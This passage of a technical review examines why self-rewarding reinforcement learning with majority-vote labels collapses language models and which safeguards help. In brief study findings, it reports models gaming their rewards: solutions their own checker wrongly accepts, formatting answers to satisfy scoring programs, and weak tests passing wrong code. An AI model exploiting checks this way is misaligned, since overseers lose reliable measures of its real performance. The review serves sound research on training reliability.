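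The test can take fairly little compute. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Testing them all took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training them with gold labels. But there are only seven models, and they fall into two groups, so the gap between the groups could account for much of the correlation. The training run needs no gold labels, but He and colleagues' definition of the collapse step does, even though they describe the test as needing none.

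The 1% threshold also shows how extreme these collapses are. A wrong answer that differs from the majority correctly gets a reward of 0, even when the majority is wrong too. Fewer than 1% of rewards can therefore be correct only if nearly every question has a wrong majority answer and almost no other wrong answers. A model that had merely settled on its starting majority answers would fall below 1% only if almost all of those answers had been wrong.

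### Whether collapse is inevitable

He et al. call eventual collapse inevitable for rewards that come only from the model's own outputs. In their experiments, tuning delayed collapse but almost never prevented it, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Shafayat et al. saw collapse with a larger model too, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same DAPO problems. The objective also gives reason to expect collapse, because a majority-vote reward does not favor a correct answer over a constant one.

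Small datasets are the clearest exception. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 of the DAPO problems, with every run lasting 600 steps of 32 problems. The runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. With 32 problems, the model saw each one 600 times and its sampled answers to each soon became nearly unanimous, yet its scores on other benchmarks held up. The model didn't collapse even when almost all the majority answers in such a set were wrong.

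He and colleagues explain this as local overfitting, in which the model learns a few isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. The model did stay about half as far from its starting version with 32 problems as with 512. Shafayat and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for a similar result on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Once all rollouts on a question agree, the question no longer changes the model. This soon happens to every question in a small set, while a large set keeps supplying new questions on which a shortcut could be rewarded. The second explanation also accounts for the small distance, because the model stops changing once its rollouts agree on every question.

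Easier questions should help for the same reason, and Shafayat and colleagues' runs on the easiest third of the DAPO problems lasted longer. The average reward quickly reached about 0.9 and stayed there. Three passes over this third take about as many steps as one pass over the full set, so the comparison is fair. They note that collapse might still come with longer training. On the easier MATH training set, accuracy collapsed after more than two passes.

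Keeping the labels fixed during training removes the constant solution, because a model that always answers 1 earns a reward only on questions whose stored label is 1. Shafayat and colleagues had the untrained model vote once on every question and used the resulting labels throughout. Training was much more stable than with fresh votes, and accuracy was about as high. The drawback is that a wrong label can never improve.

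Fixed labels don't protect against every failure, though. In one extreme test, He and colleagues made 1,024 updates from a single batch of rollouts and votes. The reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero. That model kept training on old responses, whereas the one with stored labels generated new responses at every step.

Another exception is a task where checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues used Countdown puzzles, which combine given numbers to reach a target, and had the model judge its own solutions. The accuracy of its rewards dipped around step 200, apparently because the model had found solutions that its own check wrongly accepted, but then recovered to more than 50%. The true success rate kept rising. A version of the model that followed instructions better went from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version succeeded with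 only one of the two checking prompts, so the method can still fail when the check is weak.

Collapse also depends on the starting model. On the DAPO problems, the reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to almost zero by step 200, while that of a model of the same size that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's solutions stayed above 80% for the whole run. Being larger did not by itself prevent collapse. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. All of these models are small by current standards, and two pairs are too few to predict whether the trend extends to much larger models.

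Calling collapse "inevitable" is therefore too strong for label-free training in general. It is reasonable to expect collapse in one setup, where a single model votes afresh at every step on a large and steady supply of hard questions. Even there, the expectation rests on experiments, since the theorem allows a model to settle on its majority answers and stay there. The evidence for stability is also limited, because all the stable runs ended after a fixed number of steps. The runs on very small sets are the only ones with a clear reason to expect continued stability, since the model had almost nothing left to learn from.

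## Label errors that cancel across questions and errors that do not

By the single-question theorem, training on majority votes only makes a model surer of the answer it already prefers. Yet Zuo and colleagues' models became more accurate than their own starting majority votes, so some wrong majorities must have become right. Those corrections have to come from training on other questions, which changes the parameters that all questions share. Whether those changes help depends on how the label errors are related. Errors mostly cancel when an update combines many questions, unless they have a common cause, in which case they add up.

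### Random and systematic noise

Classical learning theory makes a similar distinction. In Angluin and Laird's 1980s model of random classification noise (defined in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, 2020), each label flips independently with a probability η below ½. As with the noisy labels in co-training, this shrinks every difference by a constant factor, 1 − 2η. The learner can make up for this with more examples, about six times as many at η = 30% and 100 times as many at η = 45%. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) allows the learner more examples as the noise rate approaches ½, but still requires it to be accurate on clean examples.

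More data doesn't remove systematic noise. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) contrasts random "white noise" with malicious noise, where an adversary picks the errors. One general guarantee in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* covers malicious noise only up to a rate about equal to the learner's target error. For a learner aiming for 1% error, it covers only about 1% malicious noise.

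A language model's mistakes fall somewhere between random and adversarial errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes one such case, in which weak tests that accept a wrong program accept it every time. It cites an audit of two programming benchmarks, where at least a quarter of the audited tasks had tests that accepted some wrong solution.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures noise in reinforcement learning by J, the share of right rollouts that get a reward minus the share of wrong rollouts that do. As long as J is positive, noise mainly slows learning down. In the divisor example where the wrong answer 8 won the vote, no right rollout got a reward and four of the six wrong ones did, so J is −0.67. If we add the group where the right answer won with five of eight rollouts, the pooled J is 5/7 − 4/9, or +0.27. The pooled figure is relevant only if questions strongly affect each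 other.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues found that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution to the update caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. With 16 questions per batch, the share was 1% to 3% for two Qwen models and 26% for a Llama model. A wrong label in a large batch therefore has little influence on its own question. In the first training batch of their main model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. They estimate from the gradients that the majority-vote update made right answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

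They therefore compare whole updates. Let G_gold be the update that gold labels would give for a batch and G_mv the one that majority votes give. Then

G_mv = (1 − β) G_gold + E⊥,

where E⊥ is at right angles to G_gold. The number β measures shrinkage, the part of the gold update that voting fails to deliver. The length of E⊥ divided by the length of G_gold is the misdirection, R. While β is below 1, shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, and only misdirection turns the update away from the gold direction.

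Random flips shrink the expected update without changing its direction. If each reward flips with probability ε, right responses receive 1 − ε on average and wrong ones receive ε. The gap between them falls from 1 to 1 − 2ε, the same factor as in Angluin and Laird's model, so the expected update is (1 − 2ε) G_gold. With 20% flips, it is 60% as long as it would be with correct rewards.

Majority-vote errors are not random within a question, because a wrong majority rewards every rollout that gave the same wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues' argument only needs the errors on different questions to be unrelated. If B unrelated vectors have equal length, the length of their sum grows like √B. If they share a component, it eventually grows like B. The coherence ρ measures how far vectors point the same way on average, from 0 for no common direction to 1 for identical vectors. Misdirection is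 then given by

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority answer and B is the number of questions in the batch. The typical length and coherence of the errors are s_e and ρ_e, and those of the gold contributions are s_g and ρ_g. Suppose 30% of the majority answers are wrong, errors and gold contributions are equally long, and ρ_g is 0.02:

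| Questions per update | Misdirection, unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Misdirection, errors as coherent as the signal (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

If the errors are unrelated, R is √(0.3/6.1), or 0.22, for a batch of 256, and it goes to zero as the batch grows, no matter how many labels are wrong. If the errors are as coherent as the signal, R never falls below 0.30. At that value, a single update turns by only about 17 degrees, but the damage can build up if later updates turn the same way.

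### Agreement with gold labels

To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed both updates from the same responses for five models. Even two gold updates from different questions are far from parallel, because most of each question's contribution is specific to it. They therefore split the questions into halves and measured three cosines between updates from different halves: X for a majority-vote and a gold update, Y for two gold updates, and Z for two majority-vote updates. The ratio

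c = X / √(YZ)

estimates the cosine between the two expected updates, without the noise from the choice of questions. A value of 1 means the same direction, although sampling error can push the estimate slightly higher.

For all five models, c was between 0.99 and 1.02. On the main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold contributions had a coherence of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The majority-vote errors had a coherence of at most 0.0004, no more than a random reward would produce.

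Comparing different rewards on the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base separates the number of errors from their structure:

| Reward | Responses with a wrong reward (%) | Agreement with gold, c |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| Gold labels with random flips | 20.4 | 1.01 |
| Gold labels with flips by length | 20.4 | 0.29 |
| Gold labels with more flips by length | 31.4 | −0.13 |
| Match with a randomly chosen rollout | 18.9 | 0.96 |
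| Score from a learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Response length | – | −0.42 |

The flips by length reject the longest right responses and accept the shortest wrong ones. At the same error rate, this shared rule ruins the update while random flips leave its direction intact, which is strong evidence that the structure of errors matters. But the harm also depends on the size and direction of the errors, not just their coherence. The reward model's errors were at least as coherent as the flips by length, yet its update stayed close to the gold direction.

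The main comparisons also leave out questions on which all responses got the same gold reward, 92 of 256 for Qwen3-4B-Base. Voting still affects some of these questions, but only where every response was wrong, because correct responses would all agree. Including the omitted questions left c at 0.985, with an interval that still contains 1, but raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75. The hardest questions therefore add a lot of error to an update, even if that error has no clear common direction.

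The average coherence over all pairs of questions can also hide a small group of related errors. Suppose one misconception causes 3% of the wrong labels, and these errors have a coherence of 0.5 with each other. Pairs of these errors make up about 0.09% of all pairs, so they raise the average coherence by only 0.00045, which is about the level of a random reward.

### Repaired majorities and the remaining gap

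Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 256 questions per step, once with majority votes as labels and once with gold labels. They tested it on the 134 hardest problems of MATH-500. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66, or 20%, whereas drawing new samples without training corrected about 7% of wrong majorities. Only three of the 68 right majorities became wrong. Training on other questions must have caused most of the corrections, since almost none of the test problems were in the training set.

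The votes' misdirection also fell during the run, from 0.48 before training to 0.24 at step 20 on one fixed set of questions. At step 20, the untrained model's majority answers were almost as accurate as the current model's (33% against 35%), but training on them would have delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current answers.

Gold labels still gave the better model. On all of MATH-500, maj@64 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with gold labels. In a shorter comparison, doubling the batch didn't close the gap, so the gap must come from something other than errors in the direction of single steps.

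One candidate is the build-up of errors over time. Errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold updates. Over nine steps, their sum grew slightly but measurably faster than the sum of unrelated errors would. With an average cosine of 0.03, the part that the errors share dominates their sum after about 1/0.03, or 33, steps. If the average cosine stayed at that level, the errors would no longer cancel over a run of several hundred steps, although their sum would still be only about a tenth as large as that of the gold updates. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model and stopped after 26 steps, so their results don't show what happens later.

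### Gains from spurious rewards

Some models also improve when the reward carries no information about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gold labels | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's majority answers | 27.1 |
| Only answers that match a known wrong label | 24.1 |
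| A coin toss for each response | 21.4 |
| Any response with a boxed answer | 13.8 |

Majority voting beat the coin toss by less than six points. By contrast, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with spurious rewards. TTRL often failed on them too, although Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for Llama.

Errors that cancel can't explain a gain from coin-toss rewards, because the expected update is zero. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the probabilities, which they argue favours behaviour that was already common. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its reasoning without running it, and the share of responses with code rose from 65% to over 90%.

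More frequent use of code can explain only part of the improvement. Before training, responses with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%, for an overall accuracy of 49.4%. If the share of responses with code had risen to 90% and these two rates had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have reached 57.6%, a gain of about 8 of the 21 points. Even using code in every response would have added only 11.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports an objection that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal, and describes the question as open.

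Wilson and colleagues compared updates without clipping, and the random reward in that comparison had no agreement with gold. The agreement between majority votes and gold labels is therefore a separate finding. However, their training runs used clipping and a Qwen model, and none used a random reward. A run with a random reward could show how many of the 13 majorities would have been repaired anyway.

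In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some gold answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. These errors are systematic within a question, as in majority voting. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced, while Llama models got worse at 50%. The Qwen result fits the idea that errors on different questions cancel, but it is weak evidence because a Qwen model can improve even when every label is wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is more pessimistic about such noise. It rechecks model-written wrong labels because some turn out to be right.

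In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model improved when trained on actual majority votes. A general Qwen model at first improved on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps. Llama failed too, although Wilson and colleagues' two Llama models had shown near-perfect agreement with gold at the start, so a good initial direction doesn't guarantee successful training. A small Llama model improved with majority votes after Rahman and colleagues gave it more pretraining on mathematics and then trained it on worked-out reasoning, so success seems to depend heavily on what a model has learned beforehand.

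### Contaminated benchmarks and answer formats

Another explanation for the gains is that the model has seen the test questions before, so a reward could raise its score by making memorised solutions easier to recall. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of the same problem in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo.

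*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards, but made small, unstable gains at best with random or wrong ones. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, gold labels also clearly outperformed the other rewards on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models tested. The other rewards changed accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

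This weakens the evidence from Wilson and colleagues' 13 repaired majorities, which come from a Qwen model on MATH-500. They checked for overlap with the training questions, but that check can't detect problems the model saw in pretraining. But contamination is unlikely to explain every gain from majority voting. Llama-3.1-8B could complete few MATH-500 problems from memory, yet Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote training raised its instruction-tuned version's score on MATH-500 from 52.7% to about 58.5%, according to figures Wilson and colleagues compiled. Training with gold labels raised it to about 59%. Better formatting could still account for some of Llama's gain.

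The answer format can also distort a score. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared three base models with four models trained from them on gold rewards. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points under common scoring programs, but only 4.0 under a program that also recognised answers stated in plain text. The trained models had mostly learned to put their answers in the box that the common programs checked. On MATH-500 and school word problems, both base and trained models boxed nearly all their readable answers, so programs that checked only the box showed almost no false gain.

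Part of the direction that the gold-label and majority-vote updates share may come from learning to give a readable answer, since responses without one get no reward from either gold labels or votes. In Wilson and colleagues' gold-label run, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67% at the start to 75% by step 20. A similar rise on the hard MATH-500 problems would lift accuracy from 18.5% to about 21%, but single-response accuracy there reached 37.4% with majority-vote training. Majority answers already exclude unreadable responses, so formatting doesn't directly explain the 13 repairs either.

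### How unrelated errors can become shared

If the errors cancel at first, long runs can collapse only if something later gives them a common direction. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism. In a simplified model, each of N questions has two possible answers, and the model's preference on question i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The parameter uᵢ affects only question i, while v moves all questions toward the same answer, with strength λ, and could represent a preference for one particular number. Every question changes v, but uᵢ changes only when question i comes up, so the model takes longer to become confident about each question when there are more of them. While many questions are undecided, with neither answer above about 79%, a small chance shift in v makes one answer win a few more votes, and those votes push v further. Once the model is confident,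 the shift has little effect on its answers.

The shared preference wins this race if the number of questions exceeds roughly

N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the chance shift and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 62% for each favoured answer, the threshold was about 536 questions. The favoured answer was right on 80% of the questions at the start. Below the threshold, accuracy stayed near that level. Above it, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question, and accuracy fell to 50%.

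This matches He and colleagues' finding that small training sets are safer. In all three of their repeated runs, training on 32 problems stayed stable and training on 512 collapsed. Ding's threshold is close to 512 only by coincidence, since it depends on the chosen λ. Ding also trained a small network to compare sums of digits. Removing the shared direction prevented every collapse, and adding it back caused collapses again. The theory was much worse at forecasting individual cases. Its best predictions were right 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding didn't test any pretrained language model.

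*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) shows the end of such a process in a real language model. Under majority voting, Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended up answering nearly every question with 1. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, the share of questions whose correct answer is 1. By then the errors were shared across questions, because almost every vote rewarded the same response.

Wilson and colleagues' results are compatible with this outcome. Their model had seen about 5,000 questions by step 20. Shafayat and colleagues' model, which trained on 16 questions per step, had seen between 6,400 and 9,600 when its accuracy peaked, and it collapsed only later. The slight coherence between errors at different steps could be an early sign of a growing shared preference, but nine steps are too few to tell. To find out, someone would have to measure the coherence throughout a run that collapses.

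### Where shared errors are likely

Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worse in fields with widespread misconceptions. A model that overlooks square factors gets many divisor questions wrong in the same way, so these errors reinforce each other. They may be a small part of each update when the training set is a broad mix of mathematics, but they could dominate it when the set is devoted to counting divisors. Programming tasks carry a similar risk if the tests for many of them miss the same kind of bug.

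Wilson and colleagues also warn against returning to the same questions until errors on them accumulate. This is compatible with the stability of small training sets, where each question comes up hundreds of times, because repetition can lock in a wrong answer to one question without harming the model's other answers. When He and colleagues trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, those answers stayed wrong while scores on other benchmarks improved. Repeated questions are therefore mainly a risk when the answers to those questions matter, as they do in test-time training.

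Questions on which the language model is undecided carry a greater risk of collapse. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 responses per problem and found that very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. Answers of middling frequency could be right or wrong, which made them a major source of wrong rewards. In Ding's model, the questions that amplify a shared preference are also those on which the language model is undecided. A large set of hard questions contains many of these, and an answer the model gives out of habit, such as 1, needs few votes to win on each.

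## Classical safeguards tested in reinforcement learning

Users of classical self-training limited the damage from wrong labels by keeping only confident predictions, forcing the classifier to use every class, updating it slowly, stopping early or obtaining a few more labels. Most of these safeguards now have a counterpart in label-free reinforcement learning. The two-worlds argument implies that safeguards using only the model's own outputs can slow the spread of errors but can't identify a wrong majority answer. Identifying one requires outside information, such as a gold label, a program's output or a proof.

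### Confidence thresholds

The case for a threshold rests on the cluster assumption, under which confident labels are fairly safe. For reasoning, the usual measure of confidence is agreement among sampled answers. He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, sample K solutions to a question and compute

H = −(1/ln K) Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of solutions that end in answer c. With eight samples, H is 0 if they all agree, 0.18 if they split seven to one, and 1 if they all differ.

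He, Liu and Sanchez accepted the majority answer when H, which measures disagreement among the sampled answers, was low enough. They used the accepted solutions only as examples in prompts and did not train a model. On four sets of word problems, between 91.4% and 100% of the accepted answers were right, so the threshold is a good filter where the model is already strong. Tightening it removes only some of the remaining errors. For example, a model that always overlooks the square factor when counting the divisors of 60 answers 8 every time, so H is zero and the wrong answer passes however strict the threshold is.

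Training makes the threshold less reliable because the reward raises agreement on both right and wrong answers. R-Zero's fixed filter, for example, let through a growing share of wrong labels.

A gentler option is to weight the votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts each vote in proportion to the model's average confidence while writing the response. This can overturn only fairly close votes. If 8 has four votes and 12 has two, the rollouts ending in 12 need more than twice the average confidence of the others to win. Across four models, average accuracy was 1.8 to 4.4 points higher than with TTRL. The method also splits the rollouts into subgroups and takes a separate resampled vote for each, so several answers can earn rewards when the votes are divided. The weights may therefore account for only part of the gain.

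Confidence thresholds thus carry over to reinforcement learning as a filter at the start of training. In a long training run, they only delay failure unless the accuracy of the confident answers is regularly checked against gold labels.

### Keeping one answer from taking over

A constant answer passes any test of agreement, so classical methods add a rule against it, such as Wei and colleagues' minimum class size, Arazo and colleagues' penalty or mutual exclusion. Ding tested an equivalent for majority-vote training on questions with two possible answers. If p̄ is the average probability of the first answer over a batch, the objective gains a bonus of β times

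H(p̄) = −p̄ ln p̄ − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄).

The bonus peaks at 0.69, when the batch as a whole divides evenly between the two answers. The model can still become certain about each question, but the bonus discourages it from giving them all the same answer. Ding's theory predicts that any β above ½ is enough to prevent this collapse. In simulations of his simplified model, no run above that threshold collapsed, and accuracy held up.

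In the small network that Ding trained to compare sums of digits, the bonus also kept the network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network's answers were confident and evenly balanced, but they followed a pattern unrelated to the task. Many different changes to a network's parameters can each shift many answers at once, and the bonus blocks only changes that shift them all the same way.

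So balance is not enough even when the right balance is known, and in mathematics the right balance usually isn't known. A balance constraint has not been tested as a safeguard for language models.

### Rewards for varied reasoning

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, reward variety in the reasoning instead of balance among the answers. Their method, EVOL-RL, first takes an ordinary vote. It then turns each response's reasoning into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and compares the embeddings. Let s̄ be a response's average similarity to the others on its side of the vote, and m its highest similarity to any other response. Its novelty is

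u = 1 − (s̄ + m)/2.

EVOL-RL rescales u to run from 0 to 1 separately among majority and minority responses, then gives a majority response a reward of 0.5 + 0.5u and a minority response a reward of −1 + 0.5u. It also adds an entropy bonus and loosens GRPO's limit on how far an update can raise a probability.

A response's novelty can never outweigh whether it matches the majority answer. Suppose four of eight rollouts share the wrong answer 8, and novelty is evenly spread within both groups. The advantages range from +0.65 to +1.29 for the majority and from −1.29 to −0.65 for the rest. Training still makes a correct minority response less probable, but the penalty is about half as large if its reasoning is the most unusual in its group rather than the least.

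These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, as pass@1 / pass@16 in per cent:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 / 32.4 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 34.4 / 85.6 |
| TTRL | 16.7 / 16.7 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 35.1 / 73.5 |
| EVOL-RL without the novelty reward | 17.7 / 35.6 | 15.9 / 37.4 | 37.9 / 87.1 |
| EVOL-RL | 20.6 / 40.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 | 38.0 / 87.8 |

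After training with TTRL, the model solved five of the 30 training problems whether it had one attempt or sixteen, because it had settled on one answer per problem. Across two model sizes and three training sets, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points in pass@1 and 11.8 points in pass@16.

On this training set, the entropy bonus and the looser limit produced most of the improvement. The novelty reward mattered much more when the training set was MATH-500. Removing it there lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%, about the same as TTRL.

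Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one rollout was correct when the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. This is the most direct evidence that variety preserves the chance of a correction, since a correct answer can win a later vote only if the model still produces it. Their theorem on variety doesn't cover cases where the majority is wrong, because it assumes that the reward already identifies correct solutions.

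Other results are less favourable. When *Beyond Majority Voting* compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with extensive earlier training, EVOL-RL and TTRL both averaged 58.2%. EVOL-RL was about six points worse on AIME 2024 and slightly better elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues also found that their additions raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 by 8.5 points when training used gold labels, so part of the benefit is unrelated to wrong votes. Novelty rewards carry over as a way to keep a model's answers varied, but it is untested whether they prevent collapse in long runs on large datasets.

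### Soft labels and small updates

A hard pseudo-label assigns an example entirely to one class, while a soft one records the classifier's uncertainty, for example as 70% positive. Takahashi (2026), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, analysed when each works better. The data form two bell-shaped clouds in a space with very many dimensions. A linear classifier is first trained on labelled points, then labels a fresh batch of unlabelled points in each round. Takahashi used the replica method from statistical physics, which usually gives accurate predictions, although parts of it lack a rigorous proof.

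Whether hard or soft labels work better depends on the number of self-training rounds. With few rounds, large steps work best, so fairly hard labels and a confidence threshold help. Soft labels do better over many rounds. A classifier that fits its own soft labels exactly doesn't change, and adding a small penalty on large weights moves it only slightly. Takahashi argues that many such small steps can extract information from the data with almost no noise.

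Both results hold when the classes are about equally common. If one is much rarer, self-training still improves on using the labelled data alone but does much worse than training with true labels. The classifier predicts the class of an input x from w · x/√N + B, where w holds the weights, N is the number of dimensions and the bias B shifts the boundary towards the rarer class. Over many rounds the weights can grow large compared with B, so the shift shrinks and the boundary drifts back to the middle. Takahashi proposes fixing B at its initial value and moving gradually from soft to hard labels. Together, these nearly closed the gap with true-label training in the calculations.

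The obvious soft label in reinforcement learning is the vote share, but GRPO removes most of its softness by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the group where five rollouts answer 12, two answer 8 and one answers 10, vote-share rewards give advantages of +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68. A 0-or-1 reward gives +0.77 for the majority and −1.29 for both other answers. The push towards the majority is almost the same, and the main difference is in the penalties on the other answers.

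Even without that division, a vote-share reward increases agreement, because its expected update raises the sum of the squared answer probabilities. Training a model on all of its own samples is closer to using soft labels, and Sumit and colleagues showed that this leaves the model unchanged on average. Tan and colleagues' poor result with vote shares is therefore weak evidence about soft labels in Takahashi's sense, which remain untested here.

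Small updates have more support, though only as a way to delay failure. In He and colleagues' experiments, collapse came much sooner with many separate updates per batch.

Takahashi's warning about unequal classes may matter more than the remedies. If the classes are "correct response" and "incorrect response", they are very unequal on hard questions, where most responses are wrong. The majority-vote reward has no equivalent of the fixed bias, and it still labels some answer correct on every question. As agreement grows, the share of responses labeled correct approaches 100%, whatever the true share is.

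### Slow and frozen labellers

Freezing the labels, a safeguard from classical self-training, also protects against the constant answer in reinforcement learning. Shafayat and colleagues' runs, for example, were stable when the labels came from the untrained model's votes. But a wrong frozen label is never corrected, and fresh labels did better in Wilson and colleagues' comparison of updates. Co-rewarding compromises by using a slowly changing teacher, which mainly delays the feedback that leads to collapse.

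### Stopping at the peak

Early stopping relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorise wrong labels later. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) use early stopping to train a speech generator that controls emphasis and emotion. Their model labels unlabelled recordings, trains on them and repeats. Repeating this indefinitely risks reinforcing errors, so they measure label accuracy on held-out labelled speech in each round. They then train a new model from scratch on the labels from the best round, which keeps the improved labels and discards whatever else the earlier model learned.

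The equivalent for reasoning would be to train the original model with the best checkpoint's majority answers as fixed labels. Shafayat and colleagues took their fixed labels from the untrained model, so they didn't test this.

Stopping training early works only if someone can tell when performance peaks. A step count from another run is a poor guide, since the models in He and colleagues' collapse test failed at very different times. Training on about a hundred questions may never need to be stopped early, but for larger sets the stopping point has to be chosen using labels or signals from inside the training loop.

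### Signals that look the same in both cases

The majority-vote reward is the least useful signal of accuracy, because it measures agreement, which training increases whether or not accuracy holds. In Ding's simulations, it rose towards 1 both in runs that kept their accuracy and in runs that fell to chance.

Entropy and response length are also ambiguous signs of collapse. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, both initially fell sharply, and similarly, under TTRL and EVOL-RL. Later, entropy, length and accuracy on new problems recovered together under EVOL-RL but stayed low under TTRL. Entropy can also rise or fall during collapse, as runs by He and colleagues and by Shafayat and colleagues showed.

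Counting how often each final answer appears across different questions is more useful for detecting failure. If a third of all majority answers in a varied set of problems are 1, something has gone wrong. But a normal count proves little, since the network in Ding's experiment with the balance bonus had perfectly balanced answers and only chance accuracy. Internal signals can reveal a few familiar kinds of collapse, but none can confirm that a model is improving, because a model learning the right answers and one learning the wrong answers can produce the same values.

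### How many labelled questions it takes

A small labelled set that stays out of training avoids this ambiguity. For a single accuracy score, *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* uses the standard formula

n ≈ z² p(1 − p)/ε²,

where p is the accuracy, ε the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In the worst case, p = 0.5, a margin of seven points takes about 196 labels and a margin of five points about 384.

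Detecting a fall means comparing two scores, and the comparison is much more precise if the model answers the same questions both times. Suppose that between two checks the model loses 10% of the questions and gains another 5%, so that accuracy falls by five points. Let b and c be these two shares and d = b − c the fall. The number of questions needed is about

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² · (b + c − d²)/d².

Here z₁ is 1.64, which allows a false alarm in 5% of checks, and z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The result is 6.18 × 0.1475/0.0025, or about 365 questions. If each check used different questions, detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,200 questions per check.

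A long run needs more questions, because every check is another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent checks at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per check raises z₁ to 2.81 and the number of questions required to nearly 800. Detecting a sudden collapse takes far fewer. If accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, with the model newly failing 32% of the questions and newly solving 2%, around 40 questions are enough even at the stricter rate.

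Monitoring accuracy on labelled questions carries over to reinforcement learning with little change. DiagEvo used 600 labelled questions to choose the best round, and the calculation suggests that this is a sensible number. Monitoring can only identify the peak in accuracy, not raise it. The labelled questions must also resemble the ones that matter, since accuracy can stay steady on easy problems while it falls on hard ones.

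### What happens without the wrong labels

Gold labels can do more if they are used in the training itself. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first checked whether wrong votes cause collapse. They trained Qwen3 base models on the 17,000 DAPO problems using gold labels, majority votes, or majority votes with zero weight on questions whose majority answer was wrong. The models trained on all the majority votes improved and then deteriorated quickly, while those trained without the wrong votes stayed stable. The same pattern appeared with a model from another family and on logic puzzles.

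Masking requires the gold answer to every question, so it can only serve as a diagnostic. It also prevents a constant answer from earning reward on questions where it is wrong. Still, the result strongly suggests that wrong labels cause the collapse and that the training algorithm alone does not. Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors mostly cancel is compatible with this, because it comes from the first 26 steps of training. In Wang, Lu and colleagues' runs, label accuracy was declining before performance dropped sharply.

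### Buying the most useful labels

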